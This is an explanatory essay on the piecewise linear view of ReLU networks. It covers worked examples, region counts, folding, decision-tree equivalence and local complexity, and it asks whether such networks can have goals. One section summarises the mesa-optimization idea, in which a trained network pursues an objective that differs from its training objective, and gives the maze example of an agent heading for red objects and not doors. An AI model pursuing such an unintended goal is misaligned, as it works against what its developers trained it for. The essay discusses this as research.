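# What the piecewise linear view of neural networks implies about goals and generalization

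## What it means for a network to be piecewise linear

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training sets the constants so that the outputs match a set of examples. Many networks use a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and any network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums computes a continuous piecewise linear function. With two inputs and one output, the graph of such a function is a surface of flat pieces joined along their edges, like a creased sheet of paper.

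Research that studies networks through the shape and placement of these pieces is called the spline view, after the piecewise curves that engineers fit to data. In debates about AI safety, some writers argue that if a trained network is only a set of flat pieces fitted to examples, it is confused to worry that it might have goals of its own or behave in surprising ways on new inputs. Such arguments are deflationary, meaning they deny that a system has some property because the system is "only" something simpler. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) make a related argument against calling networks black boxes. They argue that people designed and built these networks and so already know the mechanism.

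### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A network calculates in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, and adds another constant called the bias. This calculation is affine, meaning a matrix times the input plus a constant. With one input and one output, its graph is a straight line. (Most authors loosely call it "linear".) The unit then passes its sum u through an activation function. The ReLU is max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, call it the most widespread activation function in modern deep networks. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the output layer often has no ReLU.

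Without ReLUs, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With them, each unit adds a crease. Gaines and Bi argue in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the whole network is piecewise linear because affine maps and ReLUs are both continuous and piecewise linear, and composing two such functions gives another. The composition is piecewise linear because, within one flat piece of the inner function, the values passed to the outer function change linearly with the input, so the outer function's creases cut that piece along finitely many straight lines. The composition is also continuous because both functions are.

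### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of three units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let the output be f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. Each unit switches between off (zero) and on (positive) along a straight line in the plane of inputs: the vertical axis for h₁, the horizontal axis for h₂, and the slanted line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) for h₃. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. For all inputs with the same pattern, each ReLU either always copies its sum or always outputs zero, so f is a single linear function of those inputs.

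| h₁, h₂, h₃ | Where it holds | Rule for f |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on, off, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| off, on, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| on, on, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| on, off, on | x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| off, on, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| on, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

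Three units have eight conceivable patterns, but the eighth (off, off, on) never occurs, because two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than one. The shortfall grows quickly with more units. For eight units in the plane, only 37 of 256 patterns are possible, according to a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technical blog.

The rules agree wherever two regions meet. On the slanted line, for instance, x₁ + x₂ and 2 − x₁ − x₂ both equal 1. At the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the logical "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both). No single linear rule can do this, because any such rule gives the same total for both pairs of opposite corners, and the network's totals are 0 and 2.

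The on/off lines of a second hidden layer bend, unlike those of the first. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, which computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). One of its second-layer units is on exactly where x₂ > max(0, x₁). The unit's boundary runs along the left half of the horizontal axis to the origin, then turns up the diagonal because a first-layer unit switches on there and changes the linear rule that feeds the second layer. As Balestriero and colleagues describe, the lines of every later layer bend in the same way wherever they cross a line from an earlier layer.

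The same example shows that the term "linear region" is ambiguous. The network has seven activation patterns, two of which hold only on half-lines, but it applies only three different linear rules, because several patterns lead to the rule −x₂. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use, which give counts from three to seven for this network. For most purposes, it is enough to define a linear region as a part of the input space on which the network applies a single linear rule. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that the set of inputs sharing an activation pattern is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, while a region defined by its rule need not be, as the −x₂ region shows. They also find that the number of activation patterns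 and the number of regions defined by their rules are usually very similar.

### The general form and its converse

For any ReLU network, then, the output can be written as

f(x) = A_r x + c_r for x in region r,

where the matrix A_r and the constant c_r belong to that region. Both follow from the weights. With one hidden layer, let W₁ and b₁ be the hidden layer's weights and biases, W₂ and b₂ those of the output, and D_r a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on in region r and a 0 for each that is off. Then A_r = W₂D_rW₁ and c_r = W₂D_rb₁ + b₂. In the worked example, with all three units on, this gives A_r = (−1, −1) and c_r = 2, as in the last row of the table. Deeper networks only lengthen the product.

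The rules in different regions depend on one another. The example has 13 adjustable constants, counting an output bias of zero, while seven independent rules with three numbers each would need 21. Continuity also requires neighbouring rules to agree where their regions meet. Balestriero and colleagues therefore describe the rules as highly coupled, and the class of functions as considerably smaller than it would be if each piece could be set separately.

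*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proved that ReLU networks can compute every continuous function that is linear on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces. By an earlier theorem, any such function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each with a plus or minus sign, where every term is the maximum of at most n + 1 linear functions. A ReLU can take the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). To find the maximum of many numbers, a network can compare them in pairs, then compare the larger numbers from each pair, and so on until one is left. Each round of comparisons takes one hidden layer, so the network needs log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, or 18 for an image of 150,000 numbers.

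For several years it was unknown whether so much depth was necessary. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to represent every continuous piecewise linear function, whatever the number of inputs, and that one is not. The construction can be enormous. The main sum in the direct proof for the maximum of n numbers has n! · 2ⁿ⁻² terms, close to 500 billion for n = 12. Still, the result means that for every deep ReLU network, there is a network with two hidden layers that gives the same output on every input through quite different intermediate steps.

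Being piecewise linear restricts a network rather little. On any bounded part of the input space, ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Each network still has only finitely many pieces, which matters mostly far from the origin, where a finite set of flat pieces cannot keep curving.

### Linear pieces and linear concepts

Piecewise linearity is easily confused with the linear representation hypothesis, which is a different claim. The outputs of a hidden layer can be treated as a point in "activation space", and according to the hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point along a certain direction might make a sentence more positive in tone, for example, or change a word from masculine to feminine. In the worked example, the activation space is the three-dimensional space of (h₁, h₂, h₃), and among the four corners the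 concept "both inputs are 1" lies along the h₃ axis. This depends on what h₃ tracks, so it can't be inferred just from the existence of seven flat pieces.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples: language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. Support for the weak version depends heavily on how researchers define the concept they are looking for. For example, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear formula. They got 62–75 percent accuracy when predicting whether a stone was black or white, and 99 percent at one middle layer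 when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move.

Neither kind of linearity implies the other. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input by construction, but it could still represent a concept's values as points on a circle instead of along a direction. Much of the evidence that concepts are directions comes from language models that are not piecewise linear in their input. Beren Millidge's post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues for a strong form of this hypothesis, but he told commenters that his claim was about internal features and that the map from input to output is plainly nonlinear.

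### Loss functions, goals and search

A loss function is the measure of error that training reduces, such as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. Each training step computes how the loss would change with each weight and bias, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss function is therefore part of the training procedure, which leaves open whether the trained network contains anything like it.

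Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished a system's purpose from its goal, a distinction that much of the later debate uses. A system's purpose is what someone, or some process, optimized it to do. Its goal is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, but it has no goal. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets this condition, and the objective it searches by, its mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective.

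This definition is demanding and concerns internal structure, so two systems with identical behaviour could differ in whether they are optimizers. The paper leaves open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective, which is its ultimate concern.

The mismatch between objectives would show up on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. An input can be unlike the training data without being numerically far from it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either the doors or the red objects, because training rewarded both equally. A blue door is a new combination of colour and object, but its colour values are no larger than those of a red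 door.

### Three inferences from the mathematics

Some people conclude that a ReLU network is a lookup table of linear rules, so that running it means finding the right row and applying the rule written there. This view has a solid basis. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that a piecewise linear network that classifies inputs is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each covering one convex region, and showed how to compute each classifier exactly. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) treats the activation pattern as a hash code, a short label that a program uses to find an entry in a table, and reports that the patterns work fairly well as hash codes. Some people go beyond the mathematics and conclude that nothing more interesting can be going on. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay about large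 language models, grants that these models are in a sense massive lookup tables, and says readers tend to take this to mean that the models learn only by rote, never infer abstract rules, and cannot make or carry out plans.

A piecewise linear network has finitely many pieces, so some must extend to infinity, and on those its output can only continue in a straight line. Six of the seven regions in the worked example are unbounded. Along the diagonal outward from (1, 1), the output at (t, t) is 2 − 2t for every t ≥ 1, so at (10, 10) it is −18. If this is all a network can do on inputs beyond its data, its behaviour there should be simple, often wrong, and unlikely to amount to competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

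The most sweeping conclusion drawn from this view is that a fitted function has no goals. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Zack Davis (2024) argues that fitting a straight line to points by minimizing the squared errors does not make the line want small squared errors, but allows that a function approximator could in principle implement an agent. A ReLU network is a longer formula fitted by the same kind of procedure. On the strong form of the view, asking what the network is trying to achieve is the same mistake as asking what the line is trying to achieve, however many pieces the network has.

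## How many linear pieces networks have

Whether a ReLU network works like a lookup table depends partly on how many pieces it has. Each row of an ordinary table can be changed without changing the others, so a table needs at least as many adjustable constants as rows. The three-unit network above has seven pieces and 13 constants, so this count doesn't rule out that it works like a table. Larger networks can have far more pieces than constants, although the number of pieces depends on the inputs, the depth and the training.

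### One hidden layer

With two inputs, the boundary where a first-layer unit switches on is a straight line. With three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, therefore treated counting the pieces as the geometric problem of finding how many regions N hyperplanes can split a space into.

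Suppose k lines are already in the plane. A new line crosses each of them at most once, so the crossings divide the new line into at most k + 1 stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing region in two. The first line adds one region, the second adds at most two, and so on. The undivided plane is one region, so N lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + N) regions. This formula gives the earlier counts of 7 for three units and 37 for eight, and it gives 211 for 20 units.

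For n inputs, the same reasoning works one dimension lower. The older hyperplanes cut the new one into parts, and each part splits one region. If R(N, n) is the maximum, then

R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1),

and the solution is

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from N. Hyperplanes placed at random reach this maximum. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ᴺ, so every on/off pattern occurs. If units greatly outnumber inputs, the sum is close to Nⁿ/n!.

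### Folding

Depth can raise the count enormously, and the simplest example has one input. Let

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The graph of t between 0 and 1 is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose a second copy of t takes this output as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1, so its output forms a whole tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, it receives the same values in reverse, and its output forms another tent. The result has two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies in sequence use 20 units and make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, plus a flat one on either side, while a single layer of 20 units makes at most 21 pieces.

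*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes how a network layer can fold the input space. If someone folds a sheet of paper, cuts a shape through it and unfolds it, the shape appears in several places. Similarly, a network layer can send several parts of the input space to the same place, so whatever the later layers compute there applies to all of those parts.

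Their construction for n inputs divides the units of every layer except the last into n groups, one for each input. A group of p units folds its input p times onto the interval from 0 to 1. The last layer then cuts the folded cube into as many regions as it can. For L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L units, each at least n wide, the maximum number of pieces is therefore at least

⌊n₁/n⌋ⁿ · ⌊n₂/n⌋ⁿ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ · [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n)],

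where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take 20 units on two inputs, arranged as two layers of 10. Five first-layer units fold each input five times, which lays a grid of 25 squares on top of one another. The second layer cuts the folded square into 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, so the whole network has at least 25 × 56 = 1,400. One layer of 20 has at most 211. Montúfar and colleagues trained networks of both shapes to separate two classes of points, and the deeper one followed the curved boundary more closely.

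Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened the estimates from both sides. If every layer has at least three units per input, a better construction gains one extra fold per group, which gives 36 × 56 = 2,016 pieces in the same example. Their upper bound is the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L from zero up, where each j_l is at most n, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. For two layers of 10 on two inputs, this comes to 56 × 56 = 3,136.

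The restriction involving earlier layers reflects a bottleneck. Where only a few units of a layer are on, its output can vary in only a few directions, and later layers cannot recover the lost ones. A first layer with a single unit, for instance, makes all later boundaries parallel. Bottlenecks matter most when there are many inputs, and there depth can even lower the maximum:

| Inputs | Most pieces, one layer of 20 | Most pieces, two layers of 10 |
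|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 121 |
| 2 | 211 | between 2,016 and 3,136 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | at most 616,666 |

Serra and colleagues proved that a single-layer network can always have more linear pieces than a deep network with the same number of units when there are at least as many inputs as units and the deep network's layers are equally wide. "Deeper networks have more pieces" is therefore true only for some network shapes, and even then only when comparing the most pieces each network can have with the best choice of weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to such weights do not destroy the pieces, so random weights have some chance, possibly very small, of producing as many.

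### What training produces

Typical networks have far fewer pieces than these maximums. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of activation regions in a network with random weights and biases. If the network has n inputs and N units, with N at least n, a sufficiently large cube of the input space contains on average at most (TN)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' values change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. A less rigorous argument gives about Nⁿ/n! regions for the whole input space, the same as for one hidden layer. A typical network with two inputs and 20 units should therefore have around 200 pieces, whether the units are in one layer or two.

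With one input, a unit adds a crease each time its sum crosses zero. For a unit to add many creases, its sum must cross zero many times, which takes steep slopes or carefully placed thresholds. The tent network has both, since its slope doubles with every copy and every threshold sits exactly halfway up the previous tent. Random weights rarely produce such an arrangement.

Training could in principle find such a network, because nothing guarantees that T stays moderate as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions while networks learned to recognize handwritten digits. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count began near N²/2, dipped slightly and then recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They also replaced some of the digit labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorize. Along straight lines through the input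 space, a network with three layers of 32 units stayed close to the predicted 96 regions, with slightly more when more labels were random.

In their most demanding test, they trained a network of the same shape to memorize random yes/no labels for random points in the plane. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the maximum for this architecture is at least 44 million, by the lower bound of Serra and colleagues. Memorizing more points raised the number of regions only by a small factor, and changing the learning rate or the initial size of the weights had little effect.

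A network may also fail to learn a function even when it has more than enough pieces to represent it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained three-layer networks of up to 192 units to copy one-input functions with a known number of pieces. For a function with four pieces, the smallest network that reliably succeeded had 108 units. No network succeeded with 24 or 32 pieces, although the counting bound rules out 32 pieces only for networks with fewer than seven units.

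### Counting exactly

For a particular network, finding the exact number of pieces is generally very hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that even with one hidden layer the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Computer scientists expect that no method can do this quickly for every case. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-complete to decide whether the function has more than one piece, so a fast method would also solve thousands of other notoriously hard problems. (This applies to the four definitions of a region that depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it.)

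The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input for each true/false variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The network's output is zero everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise has a small bump around each assignment that does. Deciding whether the output is zero everywhere is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. The same construction shows that it is hard to check whether two networks compute the same function. These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. Still, they undercut the idea that anyone with the weights can simply read off the table.

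Exact counting is practical when the network has few inputs and the domain is bounded. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts in one region and crosses each of its borders into neighbouring regions, using a standard method for systems of linear inequalities to check that each region exists. It repeats this layer by layer until it finds no new regions. Earlier studies often relied on theoretical bounds, which can be loose, or on sampling, which can miss small regions near the boundary between two classes.

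Serra and colleagues had already counted regions exactly in small digit-recognition networks with 22 hidden units split between two layers. Networks with a narrow first layer had fewer regions than networks with an equally narrow second layer, as the bottleneck argument suggests. When neither layer was very narrow, accuracy was related to the number of regions. But they warned that a network might do badly on new inputs if it had enough regions to give each training example its own.

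One might expect harder tasks to use more pieces. Qi and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in a square, and counted every region in that square. Before training there were about 1,150. After 50,000 epochs, the averages over five runs were:

| Points to memorize | Regions in the square |
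|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

With three inputs, networks of the same width started with about 12,700 regions. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 for 10,000 points and 6,163 for 100,000.

"Harder" has a narrow meaning here, because random labels have no pattern to find. A network of this size has roughly 2,250 constants, far too few to store 10,000 arbitrary labels reliably, and with that many points it failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. The collapse is therefore a sign of failed training. The count also fell with a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights). With 5,000 points, it was 452 after 10,000 epochs under the usual settings and 962 with the other optimizer, both below the starting value. Hanin and Rolnick saw a similar exception in their memorization test, where the count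 stopped rising once the task became too hard to learn. These networks lost most of their pieces, whereas a table that ran out of room would keep the rows it had already filled.

Totals like these also don't show where the pieces lie. Researchers study this using local complexity, which measures how many pieces are close to a given input.

### Networks as decision trees

Some researchers go beyond the comparison with a table and describe neural networks as decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, each depending on the previous answers, that ends at a "leaf" holding the output. In the tree for a ReLU network, each question is whether a particular unit's sum is above zero, and the units are taken in turn. The answers make up the activation pattern, and the leaf holds the linear rule for that pattern. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and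 ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that, for networks with one output, the tree and the network agree on every input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact conversion to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't make networks as easy to understand as the name "decision tree" suggests. People find decision trees easy to understand when they are small and each question concerns one input, such as "Is the patient over 60?" In a converted network, each question concerns a weighted sum of many inputs. A network with 20 units becomes a tree 20 levels deep, with up to 1,048,576 leaves before the impossible ones are removed. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, and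 report that the conversion can still have scaling problems on image tasks.

A converted network also differs from an ordinary tree in that its questions share weights. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, built networks whose output is constant on each region, as in a standard decision tree. A network with M units corresponds to a tree with 2ᴹ − 1 questions, but it forms all of them from only M sets of weights, so it cannot represent most trees of that depth. If no training example enters a branch of an ordinary tree, training cannot adjust the questions there. In the network, examples in other branches still adjust those questions through the shared weights.

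This sharing seems to help with new inputs. Lee and Jaakkola compared their networks with trees trained in three other ways, using 41,127 molecules tested for activity against HIV. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, their networks scored 0.728 on molecules outside the training set, and the other trees scored between 0.544 and 0.636. As the trees grew deeper, the other methods soon began to overfit, fitting the training molecules better but new ones worse, while the network kept improving. The training methods also differed, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows that two decision trees can generalize quite differently.

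### Does a network work like a table?

A network with more pieces than weights and biases cannot be a lookup table, if that means a list of independent entries. The ten-copy tent network has 61 weights and biases. Specifying an arbitrary zigzag with 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1 takes 2,048 numbers, 1,023 for the positions of the creases and 1,025 for the heights at the creases and endpoints. The network's pieces cannot be adjusted one at a time. For example, moving the threshold in the last copy slightly away from 1/2 shifts 512 creases at once.

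The modest counts in trained networks come from spaces or slices with one, two or three dimensions, so they don't show that a network has few pieces across its whole input space. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units that reads images of 784 pixels, the estimate Nⁿ/n! has more than 1,000 digits, while the network has fewer than ten million constants. Almost none of its pieces can contain a training image. The rules on the empty pieces come from constants that training adjusted to fit images in other pieces, so the network did not learn those rules by storing an answer for each piece. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that the "intrinsic rigidity" caused by repeating the same computation may help deep networks generalize.

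This does not show that the network generalizes well, since shared constants can extend a mistake to new inputs as easily as a correct rule. The experiments with random labels show that a network can also memorize its training answers, even though its pieces are not independent entries.

Even when a network has few enough pieces to list, their number does not determine what it computes. In the three-unit "exclusive or" network, changing the −2 in h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ to −1 leaves the seven pieces in place, but the outputs at the four corners become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is ordinary "or".

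A long list of linear rules can also have a short description. For an input between 0 and 1, the tent network's 1,024 rules amount to writing the input in binary, keeping only the digits after the tenth, and subtracting the result from 1 if the tenth digit was 1. The list gives the same outputs without showing this procedure. Describing a network as a table of linear rules therefore doesn't settle whether those rules came from rote learning or carry out a systematic procedure. That procedure could be planning, since some control laws that plan ahead are piecewise linear, with more pieces as the planning horizon grows.

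## Where the pieces lie and how training moves them

Two networks can have the same number of pieces but place them differently. One may have many small pieces around its training examples, while another has large pieces there and creases concentrated where its answer changes. The placement affects how much a network's answers change when an input changes slightly. Researchers can measure this placement in trained networks and, in two dimensions, draw it.

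### Folded boundaries

Much of this work builds on the spline view that Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk set out in 2018. In the space of numbers that a layer receives, each unit's boundary is flat. It is the hyperplane of points z where w · z + b = 0, with w the unit's weights and b its bias. To trace it back to the network's own input, one substitutes the linear rule that the earlier layers apply. If those layers compute z = A_r x + c_r in region r, the boundary within that region consists of the inputs x for which

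w · (A_r x + c_r) + b = 0.

Within each region, a later layer's boundary is also a hyperplane, but usually a different one in each, so it looks folded where it crosses earlier layers' boundaries.

The boundary between two classes arises in the same way. Suppose the "exclusive or" network above answers "yes" when its output exceeds 1/2. In the three-dimensional space of hidden outputs, the condition h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ = 1/2 describes a single plane. In the two-dimensional input space, the same condition becomes x₁ = 1/2 in one region, x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 in the next, and so on through six of the seven regions. These segments form two separate bent lines, with the "yes" inputs between them. Balestriero and colleagues point out that a first-layer unit can only divide the input space in two, while a later unit can divide it into many disconnected parts.

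### Slices through trained classifiers

A space with thousands of dimensions can't be drawn, but *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that computes exactly every piece in a flat slice through it. The user chooses a polygon, often in the plane through three training images. The program draws the first layer's lines across it, finds the smaller polygons they enclose, and works out the linear rule for each. It uses those rules to place the second layer's lines, and so on to the last layer. For an untrained one-layer network with 1,000 units and about 8,000 inputs, it found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million constants, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces.

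One slice of input space comes from a five-layer network trained to tell Egyptian cats from tabbies in 4,096-pixel photographs. Even this small area contains a huge number of linear pieces, packed more tightly in some places than in others. The boundary between the two breeds is a single hyperplane in the last layer, which becomes folded many times when mapped back to the input space.

The task also affects where the pieces lie. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks with the same design, one to compute the distance to a simple outline and the other to compute the distance to a convoluted outline from the same picture. The network trained on the convoluted outline divided its inputs much more finely.

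SplineCam can also generate images that lie exactly on a decision boundary. For a clothing classifier, the images between "top" and "trouser" were ambiguous mixtures, as they should be. For a digit classifier, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were plainly 3s, so the boundary was in the wrong place. A person had to look at the images to notice this, because both boundaries are folded lines, and their shape doesn't show whether they are in the right place.

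A plane through three photographs consists mostly of blends, such as one cat faintly laid over another, which a classifier would rarely receive in use. The exact counts by Wei and colleagues are not limited to a plane, but they cover only networks with few inputs.

### Local complexity and late training

A slice shows one small area, but researchers can average local complexity, the number of regions close to an input, over a whole dataset. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate it by stepping a short distance forwards and backwards from the input along random perpendicular directions, typically 25, which gives 50 nearby points. They count each first-layer unit that is on at some of these points and off at others, because its boundary must pass between them. They then send the points through the layer and repeat the count in the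 next one. In the "exclusive or" network, a small neighbourhood of (0, 0) scores 2 because two boundaries cross there, and a small neighbourhood of (1, 1) scores 0.

The measure matters because of how a piecewise linear function responds to disturbances. Within region r, changing the input by d changes the output by exactly A_r d. If the change carries the input through several regions, then

f(x + d) − f(x) = (t₁A₁ + t₂A₂ + …) d,

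where t_k is the fraction of the straight path that lies in region k. The output therefore cannot change by more than the length of d times the steepest slope along the way. Wide, nearly flat regions around an input protect it from small disturbances. The flatness does the protecting, though: the function 1,000x has no creases at all and is extremely sensitive.

Humayun and colleagues trained a network with four layers, each 200 units wide, on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Local complexity around the training images fell at first, then rose, and began a final fall after about 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps. At around the same time, the network began to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. It had long since fitted its training data and learned to recognize ordinary new digits. Researchers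 call the appearance of an ability this late "grokking", and Humayun and colleagues call this form delayed robustness.

Local complexity also fell around random inputs, so it was unclear where the region boundaries had gone. SplineCam showed that they had moved to the decision boundary. Balestriero and colleagues compare two slices, one taken when the network had nearly fitted its training data and the other after about 37 times more training. The later slice has half as many regions, nearly all of them along the decision boundary. The slopes around the training images had increased while the network was fitting them, but were small by the time of the later slice. Training error was near zero at both times, so it didn't reveal the change. A network's behavior on its training examples therefore doesn't determine its behavior on altered versions of them.

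Humayun and colleagues saw similar late changes in networks that classify colour photographs and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. But the "always" in their title is too strong. When they added batch normalization, delayed robustness either did not appear or came much later. Batch normalization is a common step that rescales each unit's sum using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Balestriero and colleagues explain that it pulls the boundaries towards the training data, which works against the migration.

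A function that changes sharply between classes needs boundaries between its linear pieces where the classes meet, but the reason they move there so late in training remains unexplained. It is also unclear how much this movement contributes to robustness, since these experiments did not move the boundaries while holding the slopes fixed.

### Theorems about local complexity

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) gives a definition of local complexity (LC) that is easier to prove things about. Patel and Montúfar add a little random noise to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and measure the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume near an input. LC is the average of this density over the data.

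With one input, the idea takes a few lines. Suppose a unit switches on where z(x) passes a threshold b. The switch falls within a short interval of length s if b lies in a range of width |z′(x)| · s. If ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold, this happens with probability of about |z′(x)| · ρ(z(x)) · s. With more inputs, the steepness ‖∇z(x)‖ takes the place of |z′(x)|, and adding up the units gives

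LC ≈ sum over units i of the average of ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)),

where a unit counts only at inputs from which its signal can reach the output. Units count for more when their sums change steeply and lie close to the threshold.

Their result on robustness concerns the average steepness of the whole network over the data, which they call total variation (TV). Rearranged, it is

TV ≤ C · (LC + e) / (L · c),

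where L is the number of layers, c is a constant that depends on the noise, and e is a correction that can be small in wide networks. C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given point can magnify a change. Low local complexity therefore guarantees gentle slopes, as long as C stays moderate. C can change during training, and Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that the theorem may not fully explain how the two quantities move together. They also prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples near an input, but only for networks with a single input.

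Two further theorems suggest why local complexity might fall. One puts a tighter limit on local complexity when small changes to the input can move each layer's values in only a few directions. The other sets a limit that depends on how large the weights must be to compute the function. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may therefore contribute, and in the same paper's experiments stronger weight decay usually went with lower local complexity. Humayun and colleagues, however, found that weight decay sometimes hastened the migration and sometimes delayed it.

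These results assume a network with one output and data confined to a bounded area. One result about late training also assumes that training has found the best possible solution to its optimization problem, which real training may not do. How local complexity changes during training is still an open problem, and so is using local complexity to bound errors on new inputs.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

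Questions about goals arise more naturally for agents than for the classifiers studied in most of the experiments above. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, and its policy is the function that turns its current situation into an action. A natural guess is that training packs regions densely along the paths the agent usually takes, since smaller regions allow finer control.

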